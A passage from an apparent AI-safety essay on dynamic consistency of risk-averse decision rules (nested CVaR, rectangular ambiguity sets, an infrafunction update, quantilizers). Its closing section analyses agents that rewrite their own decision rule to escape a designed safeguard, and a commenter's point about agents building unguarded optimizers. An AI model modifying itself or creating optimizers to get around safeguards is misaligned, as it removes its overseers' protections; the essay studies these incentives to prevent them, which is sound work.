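An agent can also avoid the conflict by nesting CVaR, which requires no commitment. It calculates CVaR at the last stage, treats the result as that stage's score, and works backwards. This is consistent, but the adversary gets a new budget at every stage. In another of Gagne and Dayan's examples, a loss of 5 requires four events in a row, each with probability 0.1. With a 10% tail, the adversary can make each event certain, so the agent treats a one-in-10,000 chance as a certainty and accepts a sure loss of 4 to avoid it. In the grid, the nested agent quit at the start.

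Worst cases over sets of distributions have a similar remedy. *Dynamically Consistent Objective and Subjective Rationality* (2020) reports a theorem by Epstein and Schneider that such a rule is dynamically consistent only if its set is rectangular. In a rectangular set, the adversary can combine one member's probabilities for the signals with other members' beliefs after each signal. In the J and K example, the adversary could then make K certain after red and J certain after blue. The plan to follow the signal would score −10 from the start, so the agent would be consistent but would never use the signal.

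Shapiro and Li (2026), in *Statistical robustness and time consistency in risk averse optimization*, explain why no choice of stage-by-stage measures gets around this for CVaR. Among coherent measures that depend only on the probability of each score, only the expected value and the full worst case can be built from measures of the same kind at each stage. They also show that almost any policy is consistent under some specially constructed measures, but those measures depend on the policy, so consistency alone is little evidence that a policy is good.

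### Counting what happens in other branches

*Infrafunctions and Robust Optimization*, the essay that derived quantilizers from a worst case, offers a different update for an agent with a set of value functions. After an observation, the agent does not judge its options only by what can still happen. It also credits each value function with what that function would have received had something else happened. Applied to the J and K example, the score of option a after signal s is

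$$\min_i\Big\{P_i(s)\,V_i(a)+P_i(t)\,V_i(a_t)\Big\}$$

where t is the other signal and a_t is what the agent would have done after it. Suppose the signal is red and the agent would have backed K on blue. Backing J gets 9 − 1 = 8 under J and −1 + 9 = 8 under K. Waiting gets −1 under J and 9 under K, so its worst case is −1. The agent backs J, as planned. K carries little weight in this branch because the plan already serves it well in the other one.

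Diffractor proves the general result that an agent that optimizes the updated set after an observation does at least as well, measured by the original worst case, as if it had switched to optimizing anything else. The theorem assumes a known environment, so an observation has the same probability under every value function. The example extends the calculation to signals whose probabilities differ between hypotheses, and the same argument applies.

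Keeping consistency this way means giving up consequentialism, because the agent's choice after red depends on what it would have done after blue. If it would have waited after blue, backing J on red has a worst case of −1 and waiting has 0, so the agent waits. Its options and evidence are the same as before, and the only change is in what it would have done after blue, which never occurred. *Relative Maximum Likelihood Updating of Ambiguous Beliefs* (2019) describes this as a general dilemma in which, without restrictions on the set, an agent averse to this kind of uncertainty has to give up either consistency or consequentialism.

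The update also keeps the agent to its original plan, which may not be the best one. If the agent initially plans to wait after both signals, it has no reason to change its action after either signal alone, even though changing both actions would raise its worst case from 0 to 8. It therefore has to choose a good overall plan at the start and remember it.

### Agents that can change their own rule

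These conflicts matter more if an agent can rewrite itself. Before learning about A, the CVaR agent in the earlier example would give up anything less than 0.4 points to stop itself from choosing Safe later, and the agent with the credible set would give up anything less than 1 point. Either agent would therefore have a reason to replace its decision rule with one that carries out its original plan. Designers who were relying on the agent to become cautious after bad news could lose that safeguard before the news arrived.

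Diffractor's theorem removes this incentive, which the essay treats as a necessary condition for an agent to remain stable when it can modify itself.

A commenter on the essay disputes how much this achieves. The commenter considers an agent stable if it almost never follows a plan that gets around its safeguards indirectly, for example by building another optimizer without them. An agent might do that while keeping its own objective unchanged. The commenter argues that an ordinary quantilizer would already be stable in this sense if the assumed limit on the proxy's errors held, because any plan that built a harmful optimizer would have to be very rare under the reference distribution. That limit is hard to establish, since plans that create new optimizers may be common among the highest-scoring ones.
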